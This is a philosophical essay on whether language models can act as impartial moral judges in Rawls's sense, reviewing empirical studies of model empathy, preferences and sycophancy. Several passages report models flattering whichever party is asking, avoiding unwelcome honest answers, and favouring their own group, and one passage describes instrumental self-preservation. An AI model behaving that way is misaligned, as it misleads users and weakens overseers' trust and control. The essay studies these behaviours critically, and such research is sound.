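Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, gave five tests designed for people to six models, including ChatGPT-o1, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3. Each model took each test ten times. The human scores came from the tests' original validation studies, which each had 112 to 200 participants, many of them students.

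| Test | Task | Basis for the right answer | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion understanding (STEU) | Say what a character most likely feels | A theory of which situations cause which emotions | 78% | 60% |
| Blended emotions (GEMOK) | Name the two emotions in a longer story | Theory and earlier experiments | 85% | 67% |
| Emotion management (STEM) | Choose the most effective action for someone upset | Experts | 78% | 52% |
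| Workplace test (GECo), own emotions | Choose helpful thoughts after a setback | A list of helpful and unhelpful strategies | 86% | 56% |
| Workplace test (GECo), others' emotions | Choose how to treat a colleague or client | A theory of conflict management | 75% | 45% |

Memorised questions probably don't explain the models' lead. Anyone can download the questions for the first three tests, but Schlegel and colleagues could not print the questions for the workplace test on one's own emotions because of copyright. The models led by 30 percentage points on that test, more than on any of the public ones. ChatGPT-4 also wrote new versions of all five tests, and raters found 88 per cent of its stories not very similar to any original. When 467 people took both versions, the new tests were about as difficult overall as the old ones. These people averaged 62 per cent on the original tests, two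 of which were shortened, compared with 56 per cent in the older samples. The models' lead over ordinary adults may therefore be somewhat smaller than the table shows.

In one test question, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the test-taker chooses what Alfonso most likely feels from a list that includes joy, regret and relief. Alfonso is fictional, so nobody can check the answer with him. Most people would probably feel relieved, but a real person in his position might feel regret if the supervisor had once saved his job. The tests therefore measure whether a model can recognise the feelings people usually have in a situation.

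A judge needs this ability. Schlegel and colleagues think models may make fewer errors than people because models draw on enormous datasets, while each person relies on their own knowledge and experience. But drawing on so much data could also lead a model to assume that the laundry worker feels the way a typical night worker would. He might sleep through most music and mind only that nobody asked him. A model could score 100 per cent on all five tests and still be unable to find this out.

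### Concepts of the body

Many interests depend on bodily states such as tiredness, so it matters whether models understand words for these states as people do. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared models' and people's ratings of about 4,442 words. People had rated, for example, how exciting or calming a word is, and how much they experience a flower by smelling it or by moving their torso. GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini received the same instructions.

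Xu and colleagues then tested whether a model agreed with an individual person less than two people agreed with each other. For qualities not tied to a particular sense or movement, such as pleasantness and size, they found no evidence of lower agreement in 16 of 28 comparisons. The same was true in 4 of 24 comparisons for the senses and 2 of 20 for movement, and all six involved GPT-4.

The most relevant rating for the laundry worker is interoception, the sensing of states inside the body. On this rating, Gemini agreed with people less than people agreed with each other, by about four standard deviations. The gap was 3.5 for PaLM and 1.8 for GPT-3.5, but only 0.1 for GPT-4. GPT-4 also lacks a body, so lacking one cannot by itself explain the other models' poor results.

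Xu and colleagues suggest that training on images helped GPT-4, because its largest improvements over GPT-3.5 were for qualities connected with vision. That may be part of the explanation, but Gemini was also trained on images and video, and it did worst on interoception. According to *Contextualized sensorimotor norms*, Wu and co-authors substantially improved models' sensory and motor ratings by training them on some of the human ratings. This suggests that better data could close some of the gap, although these models might only have learned how people use the scale.

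A more recent experiment suggests models may know about feelings but not think of them unprompted. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, on two kinds of task. In one, the models rated 751 nouns on 14 named dimensions, such as emotion, touch and morality. The best model's ratings correlated with people's at about 0.76 on average, compared with an estimated human ceiling of 0.89, and larger models did better.

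In the other task, the models listed properties or situations that came to mind for abstract words such as "justice". Another model, which Chlapanis and colleagues had checked against human coders, sorted the properties into four types: sensory and motor, emotional and internal, social, and word associations. Across 293 words, the best model's mix of types correlated with people's at only 0.37, compared with a ceiling of 0.97. In a second experiment with other words and categories, the correlation was 0.33 and the ceiling was 0.91. Models listed more word associations than people did, and fewer emotions and internal states. Larger models were not reliably better, and the models resembled each other more than they resembled people.

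These ceilings are very high because they come from comparing one group of people with another, and averaging over a group removes individual quirks. A single human judge would match the group less well. In the larger experiment, the people also responded to German words, while the models responded to English translations. Neither point seems likely to explain the whole gap, since the models' lists were also averages of ten attempts and the second experiment gave much the same result.

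Chlapanis and colleagues also found that some patterns of activity inside Google's Gemma models tracked dimensions such as "social". Strengthening a pattern made the model list more properties of that type. The models therefore contain some of the relevant information but, unprompted, don't use it as people do.

If the same is true of interests, a model might answer well when asked how a week of broken sleep affects a person, but plan the violinist's practice around the words "night shift" without considering his tiredness. That would fall short of the imagination test, since Rawls requires a judge to be anxious to find out what an interest means without being prompted. But both experiments compare models with people's average understanding of words, and neither involves an interest that somebody wants a judge to protect.

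### Speaking for a group

A more direct test is to have a model speak for the people whose interests are in question and compare its account with theirs. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) did this in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* for 16 American identities defined by race, gender, age and disability. They asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two smaller open models to answer questions as a member of each group, for example what it is like to be a woman in American society today. They also recruited 3,200 people. Some answered as members of a group and others imitated a group they did not belong to, so the study includes the outsiders needed for the score above.

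The question about life in America gave 24 comparisons for each identity, from four models and six measures of similarity. For white people, the model's answers were significantly closer to outsiders' imitations than to members' own answers in 23 of the 24. The same was true in 18 comparisons for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. No other identity had a majority of such results on this question, though women and Generation Z did on questions about politics. The models therefore often described some groups, though not all, as outsiders would.

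When GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as someone with impaired vision, it wrote that it could not fully see images of crowds at the border. A blind person might simply talk about immigration, though a sighted person might imagine that blindness dominates a blind person's view of everything.

Wang and colleagues trace the problem to training text, which rarely records who wrote it. Text that contains a phrase such as "a blind person" may well be by a sighted author. Models' answers were often closer to those of Black participants when the prompt used a name that suggests the group, such as Darnell Pierre, than when it named the group, probably because text is more often labeled with its author's name than with the author's group. Much of the text about night workers may come from doctors and employers. A model answering for the laundry worker might then stress heart disease and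 accidents, when he would have mentioned never being awake at the same time as his friends.

The models also gave less varied answers than people. Wang and colleagues sorted each answer into one of five categories, for example by how difficult it made life in America seem. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 typically covered only three of them in 100 answers. Models learn to predict likely text, so they tend to repeat a group's most common account. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes word choice more random, did not solve this, because GPT-4 began to write nonsense before its answers became as varied in meaning as people's.

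These models date from 2023. Wang and colleagues expect the problems to persist as long as developers train models to predict this kind of text, but later post-training could have reduced them or made them worse. Their measures compare wording and general opinions, so two accounts could score as similar and still differ on what matters most. The housemates' judge needs to know which account fits a particular member, but the experiment only measures how well a model reproduces a group's accounts, including their variety.

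### Predicting one patient's wishes

Doctors face that problem when a patient cannot communicate and has left no instructions. They often ask a relative to choose as the patient would have. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) cites a 2006 review by Shalowitz and co-authors for the claim that even close relatives rarely predict that choice correctly more than 68 per cent of the time. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* puts relatives' accuracy at no better than chance.

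In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, Starke and co-authors trained three statistical models, none of them a language model, to predict whether people would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One used only demographic data, one used information a hospital would probably have on file, and one also used individual preferences. The models had an accuracy of up to 70.6 per cent, and all three predicted people's wishes better than their partners did.

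The demographic model, which used age and similar facts, predicted people's wishes about resuscitation more accurately than partners who had lived with them did, perhaps because partners assume that the other person shares their own wishes. Rawls forbids a judge to make that assumption. A model that predicts from age avoids it, but without understanding what survival means to anyone. The accuracy figure is also hard to interpret without knowing how many people want resuscitation. If 70 per cent do, a program that always predicts "yes" will be right 70 per cent of the time.

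According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed in 2014 to predict patients' wishes from large surveys, and expected this to work for an "average person". Critics replied that a prediction from group statistics does not respect the patient as an individual. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) defend training a language model on the patient's own writing or other personal records instead. They have not yet finished a prototype. As evidence that it could work, they cite a study in which a model given interviews with people predicted their attitudes and preferences with about 85 per cent accuracy, close to how consistently people repeat their own answers after two weeks.

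Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that such a model faces a dilemma. If the patient's records contain evidence of what they wanted, someone can read it directly and in context. If the records contain no such evidence, the model can at best give a prediction based on what similar people want, worded as if it were personal. The dilemma seems too strict when the evidence is indirect. Someone who never mentioned resuscitation may have written for years about dreading dependence on others, and a model might connect scattered remarks that no relative had time to read. But Marchegiani's worry that a generic prediction will sound personal applies to any model that speaks for someone it has little information about.

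Researchers can test whether a model's seemingly individual predictions rest on group averages by comparing people with the same demographics. Suppose two women of the same age, education and religion want opposite treatments. A prediction based on demographic averages must be the same for both, so it will be wrong for one of them. A model that understood what each woman has at stake would tell them apart. Across many such pairs, its gain in accuracy over demographic predictions would be a better measure of sympathetic knowledge than its overall accuracy.

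No predictor could be perfect, because people change their minds. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* reports that about 30 per cent of patients change their end-of-life preferences unpredictably. Earp and colleagues add that researchers usually cannot check a prediction with a patient who has lost the capacity to decide, and that a patient who recovers may want something different. They therefore recommend testing predictors on people who can still answer, by asking what they would want in carefully described hypothetical illnesses.

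### What a good average can hide

Predicting averages can produce an impressive result even when researchers compare the predictions with individual people's ratings. Some of the variation in such ratings is between interests, since nearly everyone cares more about sleep than about a parking space. The rest is between people with the same interest. If a model predicts the average for each interest perfectly and knows nothing about individuals, the correlation between its predictions and people's ratings will be:

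r = √(V<sub>between interests</sub> / V<sub>total</sub>)

If 64 per cent of the variation in ratings is between interests, a model that gives each interest its average rating will have a correlation of 0.8. This does not prove that the model understands people, because it would rate the need for sleep identically for every night worker. To measure whether a model recognises differences between people, researchers have to calculate the correlation separately for people with the same interest.

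An average can also describe nobody. Neuman warns that a single moderate answer may conceal several groups of people with incompatible values. For example, half of night workers might want complete silence, while the other half don't mind noise if they know when to expect it. A model that compromised by recommending fairly quiet practice at varying times would satisfy neither half.

A model can also score well overall while misjudging rare interests, because few test cases involve them. Suppose 95 per cent of the cases in a test involve common interests and 5 per cent involve rare ones. A model that is right about 90 per cent of the common cases and 40 per cent of the rare ones scores 87.5 per cent overall. A model that is right about 86 per cent of each scores only 86 per cent, but people with unusual lives would be much better off with it as a judge.

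The people a model misjudges may also be missing from tests of its accuracy. Wang and colleagues point out that training text is unlikely to represent the 37 per cent of the world's population who have never used the internet, or cultures that pass on knowledge by speech. Researchers who recruit participants online will miss many of the same people, and so will not notice when the model misjudges them.

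Even when records exist, they can be misleading. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* reports that Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders, partly because of different cultural preferences and partly because of historical mistrust. A model trained on these records might correctly predict that a Black patient has no such order, but mistake distrust of the hospital for a wish to be resuscitated.

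### A study with the holders as referees

A decisive study would use interests that people have seldom written about, and they have written too much about night work for it to qualify. But suppose a manager wants to move a night-shift laundry worker from the side of the laundry where staff fold clean sheets to the side where they sort soiled ones. Probably few people have described what that move means to a worker. He might have to put up with the smell, lose standing among his colleagues, or be separated from the one person he talks to at night.

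Researchers could choose 20 interests like this one and 20 well-documented ones, and find 25 people who hold each, which makes 1,000 holders. They should include open models whose developers have published the training text, so that they can count how many accounts it contains instead of guessing. The study would then have four steps:

1. Each holder privately rates several outcomes, says which substitutes would satisfy them and why, and repeats the ratings two weeks later.
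2. Models and people without the interest predict these answers from a neutral description of the situation.
3. The predictors then receive the holder's replies to a few questions, a little at a time, and revise their predictions.
4. Each holder reads short explanations of what the interest means to them, written by a model, by an outsider and by another holder, and marks what each one gets wrong.

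An editor should rewrite the explanations in the same plain style and remove any sign of who wrote them. Otherwise holders might reward fluent prose, or prefer an explanation because they believe a person wrote it, as participants did in Perry's studies of AI-generated sympathy.

Inexperienced people are the right comparison because they have never sorted soiled sheets but have felt disgust, embarrassment and loneliness in other situations. If a model predicts the workers' interests less accurately than these people do, its lack of any life experience might be the reason. Researchers should recruit them in places where they are unlikely to have heard about the work from friends, who could tell them facts that a model could not have read.

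The researchers would calculate the score S for each interest and compare holders of the same interest. They should report the worst results as well as the average.

| Result for thinly described interests | What it would favour |
|---|---|
| Models do at least as well as inexperienced people, including at telling holders apart | The capacity view |
| Models start behind but catch up once they have the holders' replies | The capacity view, for models that ask questions |
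| Models match inexperienced people on well-documented interests but stay clearly behind on these | The three-trait view |
| Models and inexperienced people both do badly, and other holders do well | Neither view, since experience would matter for every judge |

As in the proposed study of night workers, researchers could use the holders' replies to check whether a model failed only because it lacked facts. If the model still did worse than inexperienced people after both had learned the same facts, a defender of the three-trait view could reasonably say that those people had drawn on their own lives.

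Even that result would need repeating with later models. GPT-3.5's ratings of inner bodily states were not close to people's, but GPT-4's were, so a gap in one generation of models may not be permanent. The three-trait view would gain much more support if the gap stayed the same size while models improved at everything else. A result in the models' favor would answer only that view's claim about missing experience. It would not show whether models care about anyone's interests.

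## What equal care means for a system without interests of its own

A judge could predict exactly what the laundry worker wants and still give it no weight. Rawls guards against this in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* with the equal care test, which sets a judge's care for other people's interests by her care for her own. People can follow this instruction because they know how hard they think when their own sleep or job is at stake. For a language model, it runs into an objection:

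1. The test compares a judge's care for other people's interests with her care for her own.
2. A language model has no interests of its own.
3. So it has no level of care for its own interests.
4. So the test sets no standard that a model could meet or miss.

The test requires a judge to care about other people's interests as much as his own, so a selfish judge fails it. On this argument, a model without interests of its own could still care about other people's, but no amount of care would be right or wrong by the test, because the model would have no care for its own interests to compare it with.

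Rawls's wording is also a problem for some human judges. A judge who works through fevers and forgets to eat might treat the housemates' sleep and practice as casually as her own health and still pass Rawls's test. Rawls presumably assumed a judge with ordinary concern for herself. If so, his test already depends on a standard from outside the judge, which a model might also be able to use.

### Caring as if the interest were one's own

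A defender of the capacity view can reply that the test is hypothetical. Rawls asks how carefully a judge would appraise an interest if it were hers, so she doesn't need to have it. For example, the housemates' judge doesn't have to work nights or play the violin.

But if a claim about what a judge would do is true, something about her must make it true. A bridge would carry a ten-tonne lorry because of the steel in it, even if no lorry ever crosses. A judge would think hard about her own sleep because she has spent her life looking after herself. For a model, the obvious substitute is how it behaves when a user asks it to play a part. A model playing a night worker with a noisy housemate might list reasons for quiet, reject weak compromises and ask about Saturdays. An examiner could record how thoroughly it argues for sleep in that role, then check whether it examines the same claim as thoroughly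 when it acts as judge. The examiner could do the same with the violinist's part.

The hypothetical reading gives the test some content, but the standard of care comes from other people. Neuman points out that a model playing a poor woman does not become vulnerable to eviction. It produces text that fits the description, so the care it shows for "its own" sleep reflects how people write about their sleep. A different description of the same worker might produce a different level of care. The hypothetical reading therefore answers the objection only if a judge may take her standard of care from others.

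### Equal care and equal neglect

Perhaps the comparison with oneself is unnecessary, and Rawls only needs a judge who treats the interests in a case alike. A model could do that without having any interests. If c<sub>1</sub> is the care it gives the laundry worker's sleep and c<sub>2</sub> the care it gives the violinist's practice, the requirement would be:

c<sub>1</sub> = c<sub>2</sub>

A judge who tossed a coin would meet this requirement, because both quantities would be zero. So would a chatbot that gave each housemate the same two sentences about communication and compromise. Rawls clearly wanted more, so the test needs a minimum, m:

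c<sub>1</sub> = c<sub>2</sub> ≥ m

A judge has given both claims enough care when further inquiry would be unlikely to change her decision. This may take longer for one claim than the other, since one may be more complicated. In the housemates' case, the judge would have to find out when one housemate sleeps and which of the other's exercises need full sound, and look for arrangements that neither has proposed. The amount of inquiry needed depends on the case and on what the housemates stand to lose, so the same standard applies to a judge with no interests.

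A defender of the three-trait view could answer that thorough investigation alone leaves something out. People whose own sleep is at stake are also reluctant to give it up, and they keep looking for a way to save it after a merely curious person would have stopped. A minimum that includes looking for better arrangements covers some of this, but a judge could establish every fact, try every arrangement and still not mind which housemate lost.

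### The care of a trustee

In *Speight v Gaunt* (1883), English judges held that a trustee, who manages property for someone else's benefit, must take the care that an ordinary prudent man of business would take over similar affairs of his own. A reckless trustee therefore can't excuse himself by showing that he is equally reckless with his own money. A court can also apply this standard to a trustee with no personal life, such as a bank, to decide whether it looked after an orphan's inheritance carefully enough.

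Rawls's test could work in the same way. A model would have to appraise the laundry worker's sleep as carefully as an ordinary sensible person would appraise their own. This change to Rawls's wording removes the first step of the objection. It also deals with the judge who neglects her own health, so there is a reason to make it even for human judges.

However, Rawls also asks for a desire to consider everyone, and a trustee might manage the orphan's inheritance perfectly while finding the orphan tiresome. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar describe two theories that treat desire as a disposition. In the first, wanting something means being disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to have happened. In the second, it means being disposed to bring it about. The dutiful trustee has the second kind of desire for the orphan to do well, but perhaps not the first. A model could have the second kind without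 feeling anything, provided the disposition was steady.

A role assigned in a prompt may not be steady enough to ensure equal care. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) tested several personas, ranging from an objective one to one designed to please. The pleasing persona was given 1,591 interpersonal conflicts, each told once from each side, and in 998 of them it told both sides that they were not at fault. Whoever writes the instructions can therefore strongly influence how much the absent party counts. A person's conduct also depends on their job, but we expect a decent trustee to refuse an instruction to favour one beneficiary.

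Training could make the disposition steadier, but it might be the wrong disposition. *ELEPHANT* (2025) found that the ratings used in post-training implicitly reward social sycophancy, which it defines as protecting the user's self-image too much. Learning to care through training would not disqualify a model, because people also learn to care from others. But a model trained on such ratings may have learned to care mainly about the user rather than equally about everyone affected.

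### Whether understanding brings caring

In *Moral Thinking* (1981), the Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare argued that fully understanding another person's preference gives me an equally strong preference about what should happen to me if I were in their position with their preferences. If he was right, one kind of caring comes with understanding. On his view, if the housemates' judge fully grasped the laundry worker's need for quiet, she would want just as strongly to have quiet if she were him.

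On this view, the judge would have two such preferences, one for each housemate, and could settle the quarrel as she would settle a conflict between two of her own wants. If the preference for quiet had a strength of 8 and the preference for practice had a strength of 6, quiet would win. Rawls's final instruction, to imagine each interest as thoroughly one's own, sounds similar, but he doesn't tell the judge to add up the interests. In *A Theory of Justice* he objected to utilitarianism because it merges many people's desires into one system and so ignores the distinction between persons.

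If Hare is right, a model that fully understood the worker's need would thereby have a matching preference, and step 2 of the objection would be false. But a critic who is sure that models have no preferences can use the same claim to conclude that no model fully understands anyone's need, however accurately it predicts what people will say.

Hare's claim is also open to dispute. Bernard Williams pointed out in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985) that a cruel person needs much the same insight into others' feelings as a kind one. This doesn't quite refute Hare, since a torturer could understand the pain, want to avoid it if he were the victim, and still inflict it. Addiction is a harder case for Hare. Someone who dreads becoming an addict can understand how badly an addict wants the drug and still hope that nobody would give her the drug if she became one. She seems to understand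 the preference without acquiring a matching one.

Even if Hare is right, the matching preference concerns only what should happen to the judge in an imagined situation. It leads her to help the actual laundry worker only if she also asks what anyone ought to do in such a case and applies the answer to herself. Hare accepted that a person could decline to make moral judgments at all, so understanding the worker would not be enough to give a judge the desire that Rawls requires.

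People with psychopathy, a personality disorder marked by callousness and a lack of remorse, are the obvious group to study for understanding without caring. James Blair's *A Cognitive Developmental Approach to Morality* (1995) compared how ten offenders with psychopathy and ten without judged moral wrongs, such as hitting someone, and breaches of convention, such as talking in class. Most people say that hitting would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it, but that talking would not. The offenders with psychopathy said both would be wrong even if the teacher allowed them. They were also less likely than the other offenders to mention harm to the victim when explaining why the moral wrongs were wrong.

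Blair's result suggested that psychopathic offenders did not understand what makes an act morally wrong, but they may have called every act wrong to look reformed. In *Can Psychopathic Offenders Discern Moral Wrongs?*, Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012) gave 109 prisoners a version of Blair's task and told them how many of the acts most people consider wrong regardless of the rules, so calling everything wrong no longer helped. Prisoners with higher overall psychopathy scores did no worse at picking out those acts, although some components of psychopathy did predict performance. Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010) stated their conclusion in their title, *Psychopaths Know Right from Wrong but Don't Care*.

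A brain-imaging study suggests the missing element may be a habit. Meffert, Gazzola and colleagues (2013), in *Reduced Spontaneous but Relatively Normal Deliberate Vicarious Representations in Psychopathy*, showed offenders films of hands caressing, hitting or rejecting each other. Brain regions that were active when viewers felt touch or pain themselves responded less in offenders with psychopathy than in other people. Most of the difference disappeared when the researchers asked the offenders with psychopathy to feel with the people in the films. These offenders apparently had the ability to feel with others but did not use it unless asked. Somewhat similarly, models could rate the emotional content of a word but seldom mentioned emotions on their own.

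People with psychopathy have plenty of interests and often pursue them ruthlessly. They have the level of care for themselves that, according to the objection, models lack, but they do not extend it to others. Having interests is therefore not sufficient for equal care, though it may be necessary. The research also gives examiners reason not to rely on questions about right and wrong, because a person can answer those well and care very little. None of this shows that models are like people with psychopathy.

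### Preferences that models already show

Step 2 of the objection may be false if we take Rawls's definition literally. He counts any liking for a good as an interest, and researchers have found stable patterns in what models choose.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, offered models pairs of outcomes and checked whether their choices fitted a single consistent ranking. The more capable models chose more consistently. But the choices were hypothetical, so a model gave up nothing by preferring, for example, a fall in world poverty to a free kayak. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, therefore made 20 models start on the tasks they chose. The models preferred explaining concepts to recommending products. They chose the shorter version of a task more often when the work was tedious, such as putting words in alphabetical order, than when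 it was creative. Their favorite questions led to the kind of essay they write when free to write anything, mostly contemplative pieces on topics such as memory and attention.

All 20 models tended to avoid questions that called for an ethical judgment, and they also avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. Both kinds of question are part of a judge's work. The fitted scores imply that, given two questions that differed only in whether the honest answer was unwelcome, models would avoid the one with the unwelcome answer about 86 per cent of the time. But they preferred questions from people who sounded distressed, which could be a sign of concern or a result of training them to be helpful.

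Anthropic, Claude's developer, measures some of these preferences itself. According to Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, its system cards for Claude 4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos cover only five features of tasks, such as how harmful, difficult or urgent they are. In 2025 Anthropic also let two Claude models end conversations with persistently abusive users, partly as a precaution in case the models have welfare to protect.

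Independent researchers have tried to measure welfare more directly. Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, compared what models said they preferred with where they went in a virtual environment and which conversation topics they picked. Stated preferences and behavior correlated reliably, but more strongly in some models and conditions than in others, and small changes to the experiments altered the responses. Tagliabue and Dung say they are uncertain whether they measured welfare.

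Other results give more reason for doubt. In the study of 20 models, six were so biased by position that they would choose the option in one position about three-quarters of the time or more between equally attractive questions. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found that models made coherent investment choices but also responded to irrelevant features such as menu order. *Mind the Gap* (2026) points out that what models say they prefer often differs from what they do. If a model prefers whichever option comes first, it is hard to see what good it could be pursuing.

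Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether appealing to a model's measured preferences would motivate it to perform better on tasks. They found no reliable effect, according to Wang, Lobanova and colleagues. This matters for the equal care test because Step 1 refers to the extra care that people take when something of their own is at stake. If models take no extra care over what they prefer, a model could have preferences and still have no special level of care for the test to use. It would match its care for itself by making its ordinary effort, which might be very little.

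A preference may also fail to be an interest because nothing is good or bad for the system that has it. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar consider the objection that an artificial system can no more have a good of its own than a spreadsheet, which is no better off for calculating a profit instead of a loss. They answer that only some theories of welfare require feeling, and that an unfeeling system could aim to learn, to develop its abilities or to help the needy. Its existence would then go better or worse as judged by those aims, as an artist's life might if she cared about her work and not about her own happiness. But they have in mind a system that forms such aims, revises them and pursues them over a long time, which is much more than a tendency to prefer explaining concepts.

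Neuman's distinction between three things that people might call a model's self-interest is useful here:

- **Simulated self-interest.** The model writes as though it wanted to survive. This is the borrowed standard again, since the model draws on how people write about themselves.
- **Instrumental self-preservation.** Staying in operation helps the model finish an assigned task. A model like this might really take more care over its own continuation, and an examiner could measure how much.
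- **Felt self-concern.** The model experiences its existence as valuable. This comes closest to what Rawls could take for granted in a human judge.

Neuman thinks experiments on behaviour can investigate the first two but cannot establish the third. He also warns that objectives are not necessarily interests. Rawls's definition doesn't mention feeling, so an agent with lasting objectives might still satisfy it, though Rawls had only people in mind.

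### A judge with something at stake

If models acquired interests of their own, the equal care test could compare their care for others' interests with their care for their own. But a model acting as judge might then be a party to the case, which Rawls's conditions for a considered judgment rule out.

Human judges avoid this problem because the cases they judge usually don't affect their own interests. The housemates' judge knows what it is to care about something because she cares about her own sleep, but neither outcome will keep her awake. A model with interests could judge fairly in the same way if the quarrel didn't affect them. It would be a poor judge of whether the household should cancel its subscription to the model, or whether one housemate may delete the other's conversations with it.

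The preferences that researchers have measured are harder to keep out of a judgment, because they concern the act of answering. A model that avoids unwelcome truths may be too lenient with whichever housemate is asking, whatever the quarrel is about. Human judges also dislike giving bad news, but a user can choose the model, question it in private and leave when displeased, which a court doesn't normally let one party do with a judge.

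Lasting roles in organisations would create more conflicts. Neuman suggests that if models take on such roles, a future version of Rawls's original position would also have to hide from the chooser whether it was human or artificial.

A judge can be partial even with nothing to gain. Psychologists have found that people assigned at random to meaningless groups, such as A and B, often give more to members of their own group. *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (2026) describes a version of this experiment in which the participant divides resources between two recipients. According to *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), earlier work found that agents built on language models can also favour their own group when a prompt sets "us" against "them". So a model's lack of interests does not guarantee that it will be impartial, and a group label alone might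 be enough to bias it.

### Swapping who holds the interest

Examiners can study a model's care without deciding whether the model has interests of its own. They keep the conflict the same, change who holds each interest or who tells the story, and see whether the model's judgment changes.

The most direct test of equal care for a chatbot is to tell it the same conflict from each side, since it usually gets only one party's account. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* reports that models approved of what the user had done in 51 per cent of cases where people had not. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, took 1,000 conflicts from an online forum where members vote on who was at fault. They gave each model every conflict twice, told once by the person the forum had cleared and once by the other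 party, and asked each time whether the narrator was at fault. In one version of a conflict, a teenager complains that his mother went out for drinks without making dinner. In the other, the mother asks whether she was wrong to go out.

van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, used 2,939 dilemmas from the same forum. They kept the events and rewrote the narration, for example by turning a first-person account into a story about "the main person". For comparison, they also made trivial changes, such as to the weather.

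Two other studies changed the gender of the people involved. Liu, Yu and Liu (2026), in *Do Gender Cues Affect LLM Value Trade-offs?*, wrote conflicts in which a man and a woman propose different decisions, then swapped who proposed which. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026) changed the gender of emergency department patients and had the model rate how urgently each one needed treatment.

| Study | What changed | Result |
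|---|---|---|
| Klem and Peters | Which party tells the story | DeepSeek cleared both parties in 43% of conflicts in its app and 82.3% through its programming interface |
| van Nuenen and Sachdeva | How the story is narrated | 24.3% of verdicts changed, against 7.5% after trivial edits |
| Liu and colleagues | Which role the man and the woman have | 8.1% of decisions changed, on average across seven models |
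| *EQUITRIAGE* | The patient's gender | With DeepSeek-V3.1 and Hispanic patients, changes that made the woman less urgent were 2.79 times as common as changes that made the man less urgent |

A model can clear both parties to a conflict without judging inconsistently, although Klem and Peters think otherwise. If it judged that nobody was at fault, it could only express this by clearing each narrator in turn. But if that were DeepSeek's considered view of a conflict, its answers should not depend so much on whether the question came through the app or the programming interface. For most forms of social sycophancy that Klem and Peters measured, the apps were generally worse than the programming interfaces researchers normally test, so published results may make the chatbots people use look fairer than they are.

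The changes in narration are also open to interpretation, because a narrator's tone can reveal something about how they treated the other person, and some of that evidence disappears when a third party tells the story. Still, the events remained the same, and the models changed their verdicts in only about 8 per cent of cases when they judged the same text again. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also gave models the dilemma without asking for a verdict, as a real user might. Judgments that put the fault on the narrator alone fell from 38 to 9 per cent. The model that inferred these judgments from free-form advice made some errors, but they are unlikely to explain so large a drop.

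Gender had a smaller effect. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, more than nine in ten decisions stayed the same when the man and woman traded places, and the best model changed only 5.6 per cent of its decisions. Where a decision did change, the model had usually supported the woman's proposal both times, in 69 to 99 per cent of cases depending on the model. The models often reported that gender had had no influence. The housemates are a man and a woman, so an examiner should also test the case with a woman who works in the laundry and a man who plays the violin.

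The results on emergency patients went against women with some models and were close to even with others. The researchers report them as rates of disagreement when the patient's gender is changed, and did not check what happened to any patient. With GPT-4.1 Nano, the direction reversed for Asian patients, which an average over all patients would have hidden. Together, the two studies suggest that there is no single bias for developers to correct, since a model may unduly favor women when judging quarrels and still underrate the urgency of their pain.

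The answer should sometimes change with the person whose interest is at stake. *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (2026) found that models' estimates of fair compensation for people's time vary between continents even after allowing for national income. The estimates were higher than income would predict for about 65 per cent of countries in Oceania, and for a smaller share of countries in Asia and South America. An estimate of pay may reasonably reflect local prices, but a judge who valued an hour of sleep by the sleeper's nationality would fail the equal care test.

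### Invented groups and reversed status

Familiar identities carry so many associations that a model might treat them fairly just by repeating what it has learned to say about them. Neuman proposes describing fictional peoples, the Orins, the Belans and the Taves, and giving each a population, income, state of health and exposure to risk. If a model's decisions change when the same groups are given familiar names, it is responding to the names. He also proposes reversing status, so that a historically dominant group is the worst off. A model that responds to need should favour whichever group is in need.

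Both designs fit the case of the housemates. An Orin could work nights and a Belan could play the violin, in a country where neither name suggests anything about class. In the reversal, the laundry worker could be the hospital owner's son, working nights to learn the business, while the violinist cleans offices and has practised for years on a borrowed instrument. Many readers would probably begin to side with her. They would be right to consider that he could pay for a practice room and she can't. But he needs as much sleep as the original worker did, and a judge who examined his need less closely because he is rich would not be giving him equal care.

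Models may also behave well only when they notice what the examiner is testing. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) presents 100 everyday dilemmas in three forms. One form states a person's identity, another leaves it out, and the third hides it in a logic puzzle the model must solve. A model that treated the person fairly when the identity was stated, but not when it had to be worked out from the puzzle, would have learned to be careful about labels.

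### Measuring thoroughness as well as verdicts

The swap tests that have results all compare decisions, so a judge who decided every case by tossing the same weighted coin could do well on them. To find out whether a model gives enough care, examiners have to look at how it reaches its decisions.

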